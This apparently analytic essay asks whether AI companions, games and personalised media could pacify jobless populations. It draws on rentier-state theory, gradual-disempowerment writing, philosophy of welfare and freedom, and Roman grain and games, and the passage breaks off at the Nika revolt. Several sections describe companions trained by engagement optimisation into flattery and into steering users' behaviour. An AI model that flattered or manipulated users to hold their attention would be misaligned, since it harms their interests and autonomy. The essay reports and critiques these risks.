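# AI companions, games and personalised media as tools for pacifying populations

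## What pacifying a population with AI would mean

Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed for some years whether AI companions, games and personalised media will keep people quiet once machines have taken over their work. They imagine, roughly, a bookkeeper who loses a job to an AI system and cannot find another. The state pays a monthly income that covers rent and food. The bookkeeper spends the days with a chatbot that remembers every earlier conversation, a game that generates its story around one player, and a video feed that software assembles for one viewer. The bookkeeper is not hungry and may well be cheerful. But no one offers retraining or a say in how the country divides its new wealth, and after a few years the bookkeeper stops asking for either.

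Some of this exists already. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI companions as applications for emotionally engaging interaction and reports that some have tens of millions of users. More broadly, a companion chatbot is any conversational AI designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant, so a general-purpose assistant can become one. The income from the state is currently proposed as universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Fortune (2026) counts Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk among its advocates. A large class of people whom no employer needs is still a forecast.

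### What counts as pacification

Pacification here means lowering people's readiness to make political or economic demands by keeping them occupied or content, without meeting the demands. A laid-off driver, for example, might want the government to pay for retraining. If the government pays, it has met the demand, and the driver goes quiet because they are satisfied. If officials convince the driver that retraining is pointless, they have used persuasion, which changes the driver's beliefs. A pacified driver still thinks the state should pay and could go to a protest meeting, but stays home to play a game.

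Surveillance is different again, because it works on people who still want to act. In *Homo Deus*, a talk on his book of that name, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2017) was asked whether a society with a superfluous majority would need repression. He answered that AI might make it easier than ever to control restive masses, with software that tracks calls and daily routines and flags whatever breaks the pattern. People watched this way keep their grievances but cannot organise. A government could combine the two methods, though one with cheap and effective surveillance may see little need for games.

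Ordinary leisure differs from pacification only in its effect on people's demands. The same driver might play the same game for the same number of hours and still turn up on Thursday. Showing pacification therefore requires measuring what people ask for, vote for or join, as well as the hours they spend. Basic income is harder to classify. It is a concession to a person whose only demand was money. It becomes part of pacification when the payment and the entertainment together replace other things people would have pressed for, such as work, skills or a say in government.

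### The five claims

The risk rests on five claims.

1. *Lost bargaining power.* Many people lose much of what they can withhold (work, taxes, military service, votes, order) to make rulers or firms take account of them.
2. *A beneficiary.* Someone gains from their passivity.
3. *Lasting hold.* AI products can keep people's attention for years.
4. *Quieting.* Attention that stays on such products lowers political and economic demands.
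5. *Harm and lock-in.* The outcome is bad for the people concerned and hard to reverse.

Each part of the argument can fail separately. People without jobs may keep their votes and use them. Novelty may wear off, as it does with most games. The claim that these products quiet people also needs a mechanism, which could be displacement or contentment. In displacement, a product takes time or attachment that would otherwise have gone to people, work or public life. In contentment, a person has time to protest but no longer feels the grievance sharply enough to bother. Whether this is harmful is also disputed, since some philosophers hold that a life of play in virtual worlds could be fully meaningful. Their case is weakest where use has become dependence, meaning that a person finds it hard to stop although continued use no longer brings matching benefit.

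Because the argument needs all five claims to be true, moderate doubts about each compound. Someone who gave each claim a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were, would give the whole argument about 17 per cent. Even if the whole argument fails, parts of it could come true and do harm. If companions keep people engaged for years without changing their politics, they may still cause much loneliness and dependence. If people lose their bargaining power and nothing pacifies them, open conflict becomes more likely.

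No single study tests the whole chain of claims, so each claim has to be judged separately. The type of study matters a great deal because people who watch the most television or talk most to chatbots may already differ from others. Perhaps they were lonelier, or less interested in politics, to begin with. In a randomised trial, researchers assign volunteers at random to use a product or go without, so they can attribute later differences between the groups to the product. A natural experiment relies on an accident outside the researchers' control to do a similar job. If a ridge blocks a television signal from one valley but not the next, and the valleys were otherwise alike, comparing them comes close to a randomised trial. Trials usually last weeks or months, so they tell us little about lock-in. Natural experiments can cover decades, but those available are about older media.

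### Planned policy or by-product

The claim that someone gains can be true in two ways. In the first, a government decides to entertain people so that they will not make trouble. This would be a legitimacy strategy, which is anything a government does, other than using force, to be accepted by the people it rules. In the second, firms try to get people to use their products, and this use happens to make people passive, which suits whoever holds power even though nobody planned it.

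Pacification could be a by-product of how firms build these products. A company funded by subscriptions or advertising measures how long people use its product, how many messages they send and how often they return. This measured use is called engagement, and retention is the share of users who come back after a set time, such as thirty days. Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a system's outputs to increase measured use. Suppose a company tests two versions of a companion, each on a random half of its users. One ends the evening by saying goodnight, and the other adds a question about tomorrow. The company finds that the question brings more people back the next day, so it keeps the question and tests another change. Later it may use a training algorithm that makes a reply more likely if similar replies led to long sessions. After several hundred rounds the product fits its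 users closely, without anyone at the company needing a view on unemployment or protest.

Flattery is one trait that this process could make permanent. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that commercial incentives and engagement metrics both favour it, whether a human designer or an algorithm does the optimising. *AI as Entertainment* (2026) predicts that entertainment will be a significant business model for the large AI companies and will shape their technology more than any other consideration. Both papers argue from incentives, and the outcome they predict might not happen, for instance if business customers turn out to be worth far more to these companies than people seeking entertainment.

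*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general version of the argument, that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any coordinated grab for power, because firms, governments and users each follow a short-term advantage. The advantage to users is real, since AI systems can supply limitless affection and patience, which few people can get from other humans. The paper also describes an extreme future in which land, energy and raw materials have become too expensive for ordinary people while virtual worlds full of AI characters are cheap and plentiful. That would be worse than the usual picture, in which people get an income as well as entertainment.

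Planned pacification would leave different evidence from pacification that is a by-product. A planned policy needs a decision, a budget and people to carry it out, and these leave contracts and memos that a journalist or historian may eventually find. A by-product leaves usage figures and, perhaps, a slow fall in political participation with several possible causes. The absence of a plot is therefore weak evidence that a population is not being pacified.

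A less obvious difference is that nobody in the by-product story is steering people towards calm, which counts against that story. A company that earns more the longer people use its product will serve outrage as readily as comfort if outrage keeps them there longer, and angry people make demands. A government that wanted quiet could at least try to pick the soothing products. Without such a government, long use itself has to quiet people, whatever the content, and that is harder to show. There can also be mixed cases, where a government that never ordered the games may notice that they help and decide not to regulate them.

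### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "bread and circuses" comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who wrote around 100 CE. In his tenth *Satire*, he complains that the people, who once handed out commands, high offices and legions, now long only for bread and circus games. He scorns the people more than the emperors. In the poem, the people already have no votes to sell when they give up their public duties, so they lose their say before they develop their appetite for games. Later writers used the phrase to name a technique of rulers, which is a larger claim about Rome than Juvenal makes.

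Aldous Huxley imagined the technique as a full system of government. In his novel *Brave New World*, written in 1931, a world state keeps order with conditioning, a happiness drug and constant amusement. *Brave New World Revisited* (Huxley, 1958) explained that these amusements were "deliberately used as instruments of policy", to stop people from paying too much attention to their social and political situation. Huxley expected real governments to move the same way, partly because rewards seemed to control behaviour more lastingly than punishments in research on animals. But the people in the novel still work, and the state needs the lower castes to perform the tasks it has conditioned them for. The pressure that worried Huxley most in 1958 was overpopulation. He thought it "a pretty safe bet" that within twenty years every overpopulated and underdeveloped country would be under totalitarian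 rule, a forecast that India alone refutes.

In *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, the American television critic Neil Postman (1985) wrote that tyrants had always known the value of amusements "as a means of pacifying discontent", but argued that American television had trivialised public life without a tyrant planning it. Producers made the news entertaining because good pictures work on a screen. "There is no conspiracy here", Postman insisted. He credited this view to Huxley, whose vision, as Postman read it, required no Big Brother. That reading fits Huxley's later remarks about Western mass media fairly well, but it fits *Brave New World* badly, because the distractions in the novel are state policy.

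Harari adds a population without work, which neither of them had. He argues that states of every kind, even Hitler's and Stalin's, built schools and hospitals in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries because they needed millions of healthy, educated soldiers and workers. If armies and firms stop needing these people, states lose that incentive, and a "useless class" appears that has no military or economic value and therefore no political power. *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class* (Smith, 2016), a report on an earlier talk, includes the objection that such people would at last be free to play football, travel and read poetry. Harari answered that people who lose economic power also lose political power and become dispensable.

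That step is disputable. Most retired people in rich democracies neither work nor serve in the military, yet governments court them because they vote. Harari presents the whole scenario as a set of possibilities and says explicitly that it is not a forecast. In a separate remark, which the commentary site Mind Matters (2022) quotes with open hostility, Harari's best guess was that "a combination of drugs and computer games" would occupy people without a role. He raises the problem of boredom and the loss of meaning there, and the passage contains no plan for rulers.

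### Defenders of the idea

Some people in and around the technology industry have seen this prospect as a remedy. In November 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* profiled Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. According to *Dario Amodei Suggested That Hyper-Addictive Video Games Could Be Used* (Wilkins, 2026), an article about the profile, Amodei argued to colleagues at OpenAI, before leaving in 2020, that immersive video games could calm the unrest that mass joblessness would bring. There is less to the story than that headline suggests. *Anthropic's Amodei Once Suggested Immersive Video Games Could Calm AI Job-Loss Unrest* (Faisal, 2026) notes that these were internal messages and debates, never a company plan, and that the *Journal* does not explain how Amodei thought the games would work. Amodei has since written in favour of taxing AI companies or capital gains to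 finance a basic income, and it is unclear whether he still holds the view about games.

The technology writer Daniel Miessler has made the case publicly and with less hedging. In *The Government Solution to AI Inequality Might Be UBI + Really Good Games*, Miessler (2025) calls a basic income an obvious way of "calming the masses" in a very unequal economy, but says it will not be nearly enough. People will also need something to do, and a replacement for the meaning they used to find in a good job and hard work. Miessler proposes games so immersive that people build their lives inside them, first on ordinary screens and eventually in virtual reality. Governments would pay for the games and hire companies such as OpenAI and xAI as contractors, whose task, in a phrase Miessler half apologises for, would be to keep the masses from rioting. Miessler rejects social media for this purpose because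 it can convince people that they are unhappy and drive them to violence.

The post is short and offers no evidence that such games would work. It is interesting because Miessler shares most of the critics' premises: people lose their economic role, the government benefits from their calm, and games can keep them occupied and off the streets. They disagree about harm and lock-in, and Miessler's proposal has a gap on those points. Both the income and the games depend on the government continuing to pay, and he does not explain what players could do if the money stopped. The economist Ioana Marinescu raised a version of this problem in Fortune, writing that those who profit from AI may support a basic income now but later ask why they should have to pay for it.

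## Arguments from theory: lost bargaining power and contented dependence

### Why governments invest in people

Marinescu worries that AI companies may ask why they should pay for everyone else. Political scientists have long had the same worry about oil states. Most governments depend on taxes, and most taxes come directly or indirectly from people's work. These governments have a selfish reason to build schools and clinics, because a healthy engineer pays more tax than a sick labourer who cannot read. Their taxpayers also have bargaining power, since they can strike, hide income, emigrate or refuse to fight. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource and little from taxing its people's work. It needs a pipeline to the coast and some engineers, many of them foreign, but its oil revenue hardly changes if most of the population never learns to read.

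Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could put almost every state in this position. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people repay the investment through taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening revolt. If AI systems and robots came to do most work better and more cheaply than people, firms would stop hiring, wages and the taxes on them would shrink, and the state would turn for its money to the companies that own or use the AI. Schools would no longer add to that revenue. A government that taxed its AI companies heavily to support everyone else would also risk falling behind a rival that lets its own reinvest.

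Drago and Laine call the resulting incentive to neglect people the intelligence curse, and they suggest watching the tax base for signs of it. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. By comparison, oil brings in about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

People can also withhold military service, and technology has changed the value of that service before. Drago and Laine cite research on the ancient world, where bronze was so scarce that only a small elite in chariots could fight with it. Iron was common enough to arm whole infantry armies, and as it spread, power became more widely shared and economic inequality fell. Armies of autonomous drones would shift military power back towards a small elite.

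The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of democracy. European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power partly because unrest threatened their safety and stopped their factories. Workers who have been replaced by machines cannot stop production by striking. Carvalho adds that AI may also make people less willing to protest, through surveillance and through nearly unlimited virtual worlds that "distract and sedate the population". People could design their own partners or request films in which they play the lead. He compares these worlds to the happiness drug in *Brave New World* and expects them to calm people, whereas social media now stirs up hatred to hold their attention. He offers no evidence that they would have this calming effect, and he presents the whole scenario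 as an unlikely worst case.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another. For example, people with less money have less say over what media companies produce, and changes in the media may affect how they vote. The paper also discusses superstimuli and behavioural management. A superstimulus is an artificial object that triggers a natural response more strongly than the real thing. Herring gull chicks peck more often at a striped red rod than at a lifelike model of their parent's head. A companion with endless patience might act on the human wish for company in the same way, and whoever runs it could use that pull to steer what people do. However, the gull example doesn't show that the pull would last for years.

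### What oil states did with the money

The main empirical support for the analogy is research on the "resource curse", the idea that oil and mineral wealth leaves countries worse off. *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, by the political scientists Smith and Waldner, summarises two decades of this work, which links oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. Comparisons between countries can mislead, since Norway and the Democratic Republic of the Congo differ in much more than how they spend their resource income.

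Some writers on AI also overstate the curse. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Drago and Laine are more careful, and quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 Oman and Equatorial Guinea had almost the same resource income per head, slightly above 8,000 dollars, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

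Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference mainly to rulers' fear of revolt. Rulers with resource income spend it on their people when the threat is credible, and otherwise keep most of it. Oman's sultan took power during an armed rebellion. If this explanation is right, resource income removes the economic reason to look after people but can leave a political one, and a government with only the political reason will want the cheapest way to keep people calm. In Oman that meant clinics and schools, although several Gulf monarchies now also spend heavily on concerts, sport and games.

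### A ruler's budget, with invented numbers

A small calculation, using only invented numbers, shows how the cheapest way of keeping people calm could shift from schools to games. In this example, a ruler with no goodwill is deciding how to spend money on one citizen. If the ruler does nothing, the citizen's discontent will cause 10 units of damage a year, through riots, sabotage or a lost election. Schooling prevents 30 per cent of the damage, cash 90 per cent, force 70 per cent and entertainment 40 per cent. Each option's net value is the revenue it returns plus the damage it prevents, minus its cost.

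| Option | Cost | Damage prevented | Revenue, if workers produce it | Net value | Revenue, if machines produce it | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 10 | 3 | 25 | +18 | 0 | −7 |
| Cash | 8 | 9 | 2 | +3 | 0 | +1 |
| Force | 6 | 7 | −5 | −4 | 0 | +1 |
| Entertainment | 1 | 4 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +3 |

When workers produce the revenue, schooling is easily the ruler's best option. Force loses money because frightened people work badly, and entertainment takes up some working hours. When machines produce the revenue, nothing the ruler does to citizens affects it. Schooling then becomes the worst option and entertainment the best, because entertainment is so cheap, even though it calms people much less than cash does.

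Schooling ranks last under most assumptions, since this only requires a year of school to cost more than the resulting calm is worth. Entertainment's high ranking is much more sensitive to the assumptions. If games prevented less than 20 per cent of the damage, cash and force would both rank above them, and the 40 per cent in the table is a guess that still needs evidence. Cheaper surveillance could also change the result. If AI halved the cost of force to 3, the net value of force would rise to 4, and a ruler choosing a single option would pick it over entertainment. The calculation also leaves out rulers' beliefs, loyalties and family ties to the population.

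### Votes, Norway and cheap generosity

As long as votes count, voters can remove an elected government that neglects them, whatever the source of its revenue. Norway is the usual example. Its oil fund holds more than 1.7 trillion dollars, over 300,000 for each inhabitant, and the country ranks second on the United Nations' index of human development. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, and that few states can copy this. They cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

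That finding supports the critics more than Drago and Laine acknowledge. Many of the countries that expect large incomes from AI are established democracies, so they resemble Norway before it found oil more than they resemble Congo. However, Norway still needed its workers after it found oil. Most Norwegians kept their jobs, and around 70 per cent of state revenue still comes from sources other than oil. No country has yet shown that democracy lasts when most people's work has no value to the state.

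Votes also protect a payment less reliably than they might seem to. In 2021 the United States expanded its child tax credit, and child poverty fell to 5.2 per cent on the Census Bureau's supplemental measure. Congress let the expansion lapse at the end of the year, although the parents who lost the money could in principle all have voted to keep it. The child poverty rate rose to 12.4 per cent in 2022.

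A second objection is that enough wealth makes generosity almost free. *Open Thread 415*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, calculates that if the economy grows a hundredfold, redistributing 1 per cent of wealth would leave people without savings as well off as they are now. If it grows a millionfold, 0.0001 per cent would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2 per cent of income through charity and 25 per cent through government. The ruler in the table would therefore need very little goodwill to pay for everyone. The post concedes that people in the first industries to be automated may have a very bad time before the growth arrives.

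The objection is strong for goods that machines can make, and weaker for land. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which AI makes some goods very cheap while land, good locations and energy connections stay scarce. In the model, rents on the scarce things rise only if total spending on the automated goods falls, which frees money to compete for land. If lower prices lead people to buy so much more that their total spending doesn't fall, rents don't rise. If rents do rise, a basic income could buy plenty of software and still not cover the rent on a flat in a city with a hospital. That would be a mild version of the extreme future Kulveit and colleagues describe.

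Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) raises a different doubt. It argues that a lone individual has never had bargaining power against a society united against them, with or without AI, yet societies seldom take everything from such people because the powerful don't collude enough. It adds that AI systems in China and America are unlikely to collude either, and that cheap models may spread ownership widely. This is a good reply to fears of a conspiracy, but a weaker one to Drago and Laine, since firms can each stop hiring without consulting one another.

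*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. This would probably concentrate power among a few people, which the essay accepts as a real risk, rather than disempower everybody. The essay also doubts that harmful media would spread unchecked, because people whom AI exploits would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who flourish. Because the change is gradual, societies could also respond as problems appear. But a contented person who has stopped asking for things may not look like someone doing badly. The essay itself also imagines a world in which people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the risks.

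### Why the motive may be strongest during a transition

People with no power at all would not need pacifying, as the calculation above shows if we vary the damage a citizen can do. If that damage is 20 units instead of 10, and machines still produce the revenue, cash is worth 10 to the ruler, force 8 and entertainment 7, so the ruler pays cash. If it is 1 unit, every option costs more than it saves, and the ruler does nothing. Entertainment is the best single choice only between 2.5 and 14 units, where distracting people is worth the expense but the threat they pose is too small to justify paying them.

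A ruler can also combine cash with games, as Miessler proposes. When the potential damage is 20 units, cash reduces it to 2, and games that calm 40 per cent of the remainder would prevent another 0.8. Games are therefore not worth adding at a cost of 1 unit, but they are if AI lowers that cost to 0.2. Cheaper games make the ruler more likely to provide both while people remain dangerous. As people's power fades, the ruler drops the cash first and keeps the games.

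This suggests that the motive to pacify is strongest during the transition, when many people have lost their work but still have votes and organisations and remember a better position. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes a related point about authoritarian states, which would face a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens while losing some control over AI itself. Carvalho extends the logic to a world in which robots serve a tiny elite and the rest of humanity is gone. In his story, sedation is useful only during the transition to that world.

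Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people for long, even during the transition. Rulers who make concessions under pressure can withdraw them later, and with AI surveillance and drones they could spot and defeat almost any uprising. If so, rulers might benefit from keeping people entertained only for a short time. Companies also gain little from entertaining people who have no money, so their commercial motive would last only as long as someone gives those people an income to spend.

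### Whether contented idleness is a harm

Suppose the income continues and people really are happy. The best-known argument that something is still missing comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like. They float in a tank with electrodes on their brains, believing that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thinks most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not just feel that we are doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in touch with a reality that people did not make. If he is right, good experiences are not all that matters to us.

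Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, distrust the intuition that we should refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Jeremy Bentham thought that, prejudice aside, the children's game of push-pin was worth as much as poetry if it gave as much pleasure. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question in 2010 by asking students to imagine that they were already in the machine. About half chose to stay, and far more did so when told that they were prisoners in real life. Perhaps Nozick's readers are partly reluctant to give up the life they know. People who had spent ten years with an AI companion would feel the same reluctance, so their wish to stay would not settle the matter either.

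Nozick's experience machine is an imperfect model of games and companions. Players know that they are playing, and many play with other people, so their friendships and skills can be real. A companion is closer to the machine when its user wrongly believes that it cares about them.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster questions whether contentment shows that people have not been harmed. He discusses the fox that cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. The fox no longer wants them, but it would be odd to conclude that keeping grapes from foxes does no harm. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that a person's narrow options have shaped without their noticing. He distinguishes it from learning by experience and from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. A former accountant who prefers leisure after trying both work and leisure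 has learned from experience, while one who stopped wanting work after two hundred rejections may have adapted.

Anti-paternalists will object that everyone's preferences adapt to something, and that a theory that discounts what poor or idle people say they want gives officials an excuse to overrule them. That danger is real, but Elster's argument shows only that a government cannot cite people's contentment as proof that they consented to an arrangement that removed their alternatives. Accepting this does not require confiscating the games.

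Philip Pettit's theory of freedom applies even if the contentment is genuine and nobody's preferences have adapted. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their life at will, whether or not they use it. The slave of a kind master may do as he likes, but only while the master allows it. A population that lives on a payment it cannot defend is in much the same position. Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost no freedom. But small risks add up over a lifetime. If, for illustration, there were a 2 per cent chance each year that the payer would stop paying, the chance of this happening within forty years would be about 55 per cent. Drago and Laine likewise write that people should worry about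 the long-run stability of any arrangement in which they have no power.

Several writers accept that the poor of the future may be comfortable but still object to permanent inequality. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* grants that governments could end material want with wealth from AI, but warns of a static society in which today's differences in power become permanent. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a description of the best case as a richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static" Norway. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* criticises a scenario for treating a permanent underclass, rich by 2026 standards, as tolerable. In that scenario the wealthy end up in control because people can sell their claims on resources in space, and the essay notes that the system's designers could forbid such sales.

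Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is the fullest defence of a life without useful work. Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of AI, imagines a world where machines do everything better than people, so that even raising children or keeping fit no longer requires human effort. He thinks such lives could still contain pleasure, rich experience, activities pursued for their own sake, self-chosen purposes, and ties to other people and traditions. Golfers, for example, do not need to get a ball into a hole, but the aim still gives them a purpose for an afternoon. This is a serious answer to the view that a life without work must be empty. But Bostrom deliberately assumes that the world has already solved its practical and political problems, so his argument does not address Pettit's objection, which is about who has the power to end the utopia.

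### Leave, choose otherwise, contest

These arguments disagree about what makes a life go well, but a government can judge an arrangement without settling that question, by asking whether the people in it can leave, choose something else and contest the terms. If they can do all three, they have a claim to be left alone, even if they play games all day. Happy people still have a grievance if they can do none of these things.

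People are free to leave a product if they can stop using it without losing anything unrelated to it. A player who quits a game should keep their income and their access to public services. AI companions make leaving harder because the user may lose what feels like a friend, along with years of shared history. Dependence can also keep people from leaving. Someone who has tried to stop several times and failed is not really free to leave, even if cancelling is easy.

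People can choose otherwise only if they have a worthwhile alternative. Elster suggests that if people are free both to do something and not to do it, necessity cannot explain why they want to do it. A retired teacher who spends the day on a game, but could join a choir or tutor children, meets that condition fairly well. A bookkeeper who lost a job to an AI system and can find neither work nor retraining does not, even though nobody forces the bookkeeper to open the app.

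Contesting means being able to change the terms, through a vote, a court, a union or a protest, with a real chance of success. The idea comes from Pettit, who holds that power stops being arbitrary when the people under it can challenge its decisions effectively, so a complaints form is not enough. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that formal rights to contest decisions become ineffective if people lose the expertise and standing to use them. In his simulations, safeguards of this kind do not prevent an irreversible loss of human capacity, but they delay it, so that it occurs after 25 to 35 years instead of 15 to 20. Those figures follow from the model's assumptions and no field data support them, though it is plausible that unused political skills decay.

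Giving everyone a personal AI advocate might help people to contest decisions. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this would probably not be enough, because millions of advocates, each loyal to one user, could struggle to coordinate against a company or state that is already coordinated. Workers who could not bargain alone responded to the same difficulty by forming unions. But unions got their bargaining power mainly from strikes, and people without work cannot strike, so they would depend much more on votes, courts and the ability to organise.

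## The historical record: grain, games and state entertainment

The invented budget above assumes that entertainment prevents 40 per cent of the damage discontented people might do. Historians cannot supply the true percentage. They can often establish what a ruler hoped to get from paying for entertainment, how the scheme worked and what it cost. It is much harder to tell whether the scheme kept people quiet, because historians cannot observe what would have happened without it. A government that pays for games usually also pays for soldiers, and often for bread, and any of these could explain why the population stayed calm. The government may also put on more games when it expects trouble.

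### Who received grain in Rome

Rome's grain dole began in 123 BCE, when a law proposed by the politician Gaius Gracchus let citizens in the city buy a set amount of grain each month at a low fixed price. Later politicians made the grain free, and at its peak in the 50s BCE the list held more than 300,000 people. In an essay on the phrase "bread and circuses" in *Collections*, Devereaux (2024) notes that Julius Caesar then cut the list to 150,000 and that Augustus, the first emperor, settled on 200,000, or one resident in five in a city of about a million. Only adult male citizens received grain, so slaves and foreigners got nothing, and women and children depended on a man's ration.

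The ration was five modii a month, or about 33 kilograms of unmilled wheat. Devereaux estimates that a household needed 100 to 200 modii a year. The dole supplied 60, so a family still had to find between 40 and 70 per cent of its grain elsewhere and pay for all its other food. Most recipients probably still worked, living on irregular day labour. The dole was much less generous than the basic income that people now propose for a world without jobs.

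The emperor's grain did make bread riots rarer. Merchants and rich households had less reason to hoard when they knew he controlled about a fifth of the city's supply. But a government that gives bread to people who riot for it has met their demand, so by this report's definition the grain was mostly a concession. The games are the better candidate for pacification.

Devereaux once estimated that the dole cost the treasury around 60 million sesterces a year, against well over 400 million for the army. The dole therefore cost about 300 sesterces per recipient, a third of a legionary's basic yearly pay under Augustus. Much of the grain was tax from farmers in Egypt and North Africa, so Rome's poor lived partly on revenue that did not come from their own work, as citizens of a rentier state do.

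### Days of games, and who paid for them

Most Roman games were part of religious festivals and predated the emperors. Under the republic, the treasury gave the magistrate in charge a budget, and ambitious magistrates added their own money, hoping to win higher office. Emperors took over much of this role and put on more games to celebrate victories and anniversaries. *Circus Factions* (Cameron, 1976) gives 77 days of public games a year under Augustus and 177 by the fourth century. Chariot races drew the largest crowds.

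No complete accounts of what the shows cost survive. An inscribed calendar from the mid-first century CE lists the treasury's share for some festivals, including 760,000 sesterces for the Roman Games and 600,000 for the Plebeian Games. Together these two sums are about 2 per cent of Devereaux's figure for the dole. The sponsors' own spending would add a good deal, but the shows were probably much cheaper than the grain, and far cheaper than the army.

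The games also took up less of people's time than the number of days suggests. The Circus Maximus could hold up to 250,000 people for a race, a quarter of the city. Even if all 77 days under Augustus had been race days with full stands, the average resident could have attended only about 19 times a year, and many of those days offered plays in much smaller theatres. At that rate, displacement can hardly have had much effect. If the games kept Romans quiet, they did so by making people feel better about their lives or about the emperor. Companion chatbots have no such limit on attendance, because anyone with a phone can use one at any hour.

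### Juvenal, Fronto and modern historians

Juvenal mocked the people for wanting only bread and games, but he did not claim that emperors had planned it. The orator Fronto came closer to that claim in the 160s, and he approved. In a letter that Cameron quotes, Fronto praises the emperor Trajan for looking after actors and charioteers, because a government's success "depends on amusements as much as more serious things". Fronto thought that neglecting serious business did more damage but that neglecting amusements caused more discontent. He ranked shows above grain because the dole won over only the poor who were registered for it, one at a time, while shows kept the whole population in good humour.

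Fronto's remarks are good evidence that people near the top of Roman government thought of games as a way to keep the public content, but they do little to show that games had this effect. He was writing to Lucius Verus, a co-emperor with a passion for chariot racing, who would have liked to hear that supporting the races was good government.

The French historian Paul Veyne rejects the idea that games were meant to take people's minds off politics. In *Bread and Circuses* (1976), he treats them as part of a wider custom he calls euergetism, from the Greek for doing good. Rich men all over the Greek and Roman world paid for games, baths and banquets in their own towns, including towns where the crowd threatened nobody. Giving showed that a man was important and knew what his position required. The emperor did the same on a larger scale in Rome, to show that he cared about his people's regard.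 Veyne's account explains why the custom was so widespread and so old. It doesn't rule out Fronto's, since emperors who inherited the custom could also find it useful and spend more on it.

The dates count against the idea that Romans sold their votes for bread. Caesar, who did most to destroy the republic, halved the grain dole. Devereaux argues that people gave up their political rights for peace, after civil wars that lasted on and off from 91 to 31 BCE. By his rough estimate, which he thinks is somewhat too high, Italy supplied about 170,000 soldiers a year throughout that period, and they mostly fought and killed one another.

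Bread and games might still have kept later Romans from asking for their votes back. In 38 CE the emperor Caligula tried to restore popular elections, but the attempt failed because the people showed no interest and too few candidates came forward. This looks like strong evidence of pacification, but Cameron argues instead that the vote had stopped being useful long before the people lost it. When they cared about something, such as the price of grain or an unfair tax, they could now go to the games and shout at the emperor directly.

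### Making demands at the races

Cicero wrote in 56 BCE that the games revealed public opinion better than elections or public meetings, where politicians could hire a crowd. Under the emperors, it became established practice for the crowd to chant requests at the games, and custom obliged the emperor to answer. Cameron finds that emperors usually agreed. Tiberius fixed the price of grain after an outcry in 19 CE, and Nero reviewed the system of indirect taxes after protests against the collectors in 58. The outcry and the protests probably both took place at the games. An emperor who refused a request was expected to give a reason, even on small matters. When a crowd asked Hadrian to free a charioteer, he replied that it was not proper for him to free another man's slave.

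An emperor who refused a crowd's request harshly could endanger himself as well as the crowd. Early in AD 41, a crowd at the races begged Caligula for lower taxes. He sent men into the stands to seize and execute those who were shouting. The historian Josephus reports that the killings strengthened the resolve of the officer who murdered Caligula a few weeks later.

Emperors could have avoided the crowd's complaints by staying away from the games, but Cameron suggests three reasons why they came. They could usually expect cheers, they wanted to look like citizens among citizens, and letting people complain worked as a safety valve. "A grievance aired, even if fruitlessly, is a grievance halved", he writes, and he notes that Caligula and Domitian, who punished insults from the stage most harshly, were both killed by conspirators. Two assassinations are weak evidence for the safety-valve explanation,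 particularly since palace insiders carried out both.

Still, the safety valve differs from distraction. On this view, people calmed down partly because they had confronted the emperor in public, and sometimes because they had got what they wanted. The games gave ordinary Romans some bargaining power as well as entertainment. A personalised video feed could entertain people without giving them that power, since its viewers never gather in front of anyone who has to answer them.

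### The Nika revolt of 532

In Constantinople, the capital of the eastern empire, racing fans supported the Blues or the Greens. These circus factions had their own blocks of seats in the Hippodrome, the city's racecourse, and employed dancers, actors and animal tamers. *Abusing Your Rulers* (Feeney, 2026) puts the number of enrolled Greens at about 1,500 at the start of the seventh century. They sat almost opposite the emperor's box and chanted together under a leader, much as football ultras do today.

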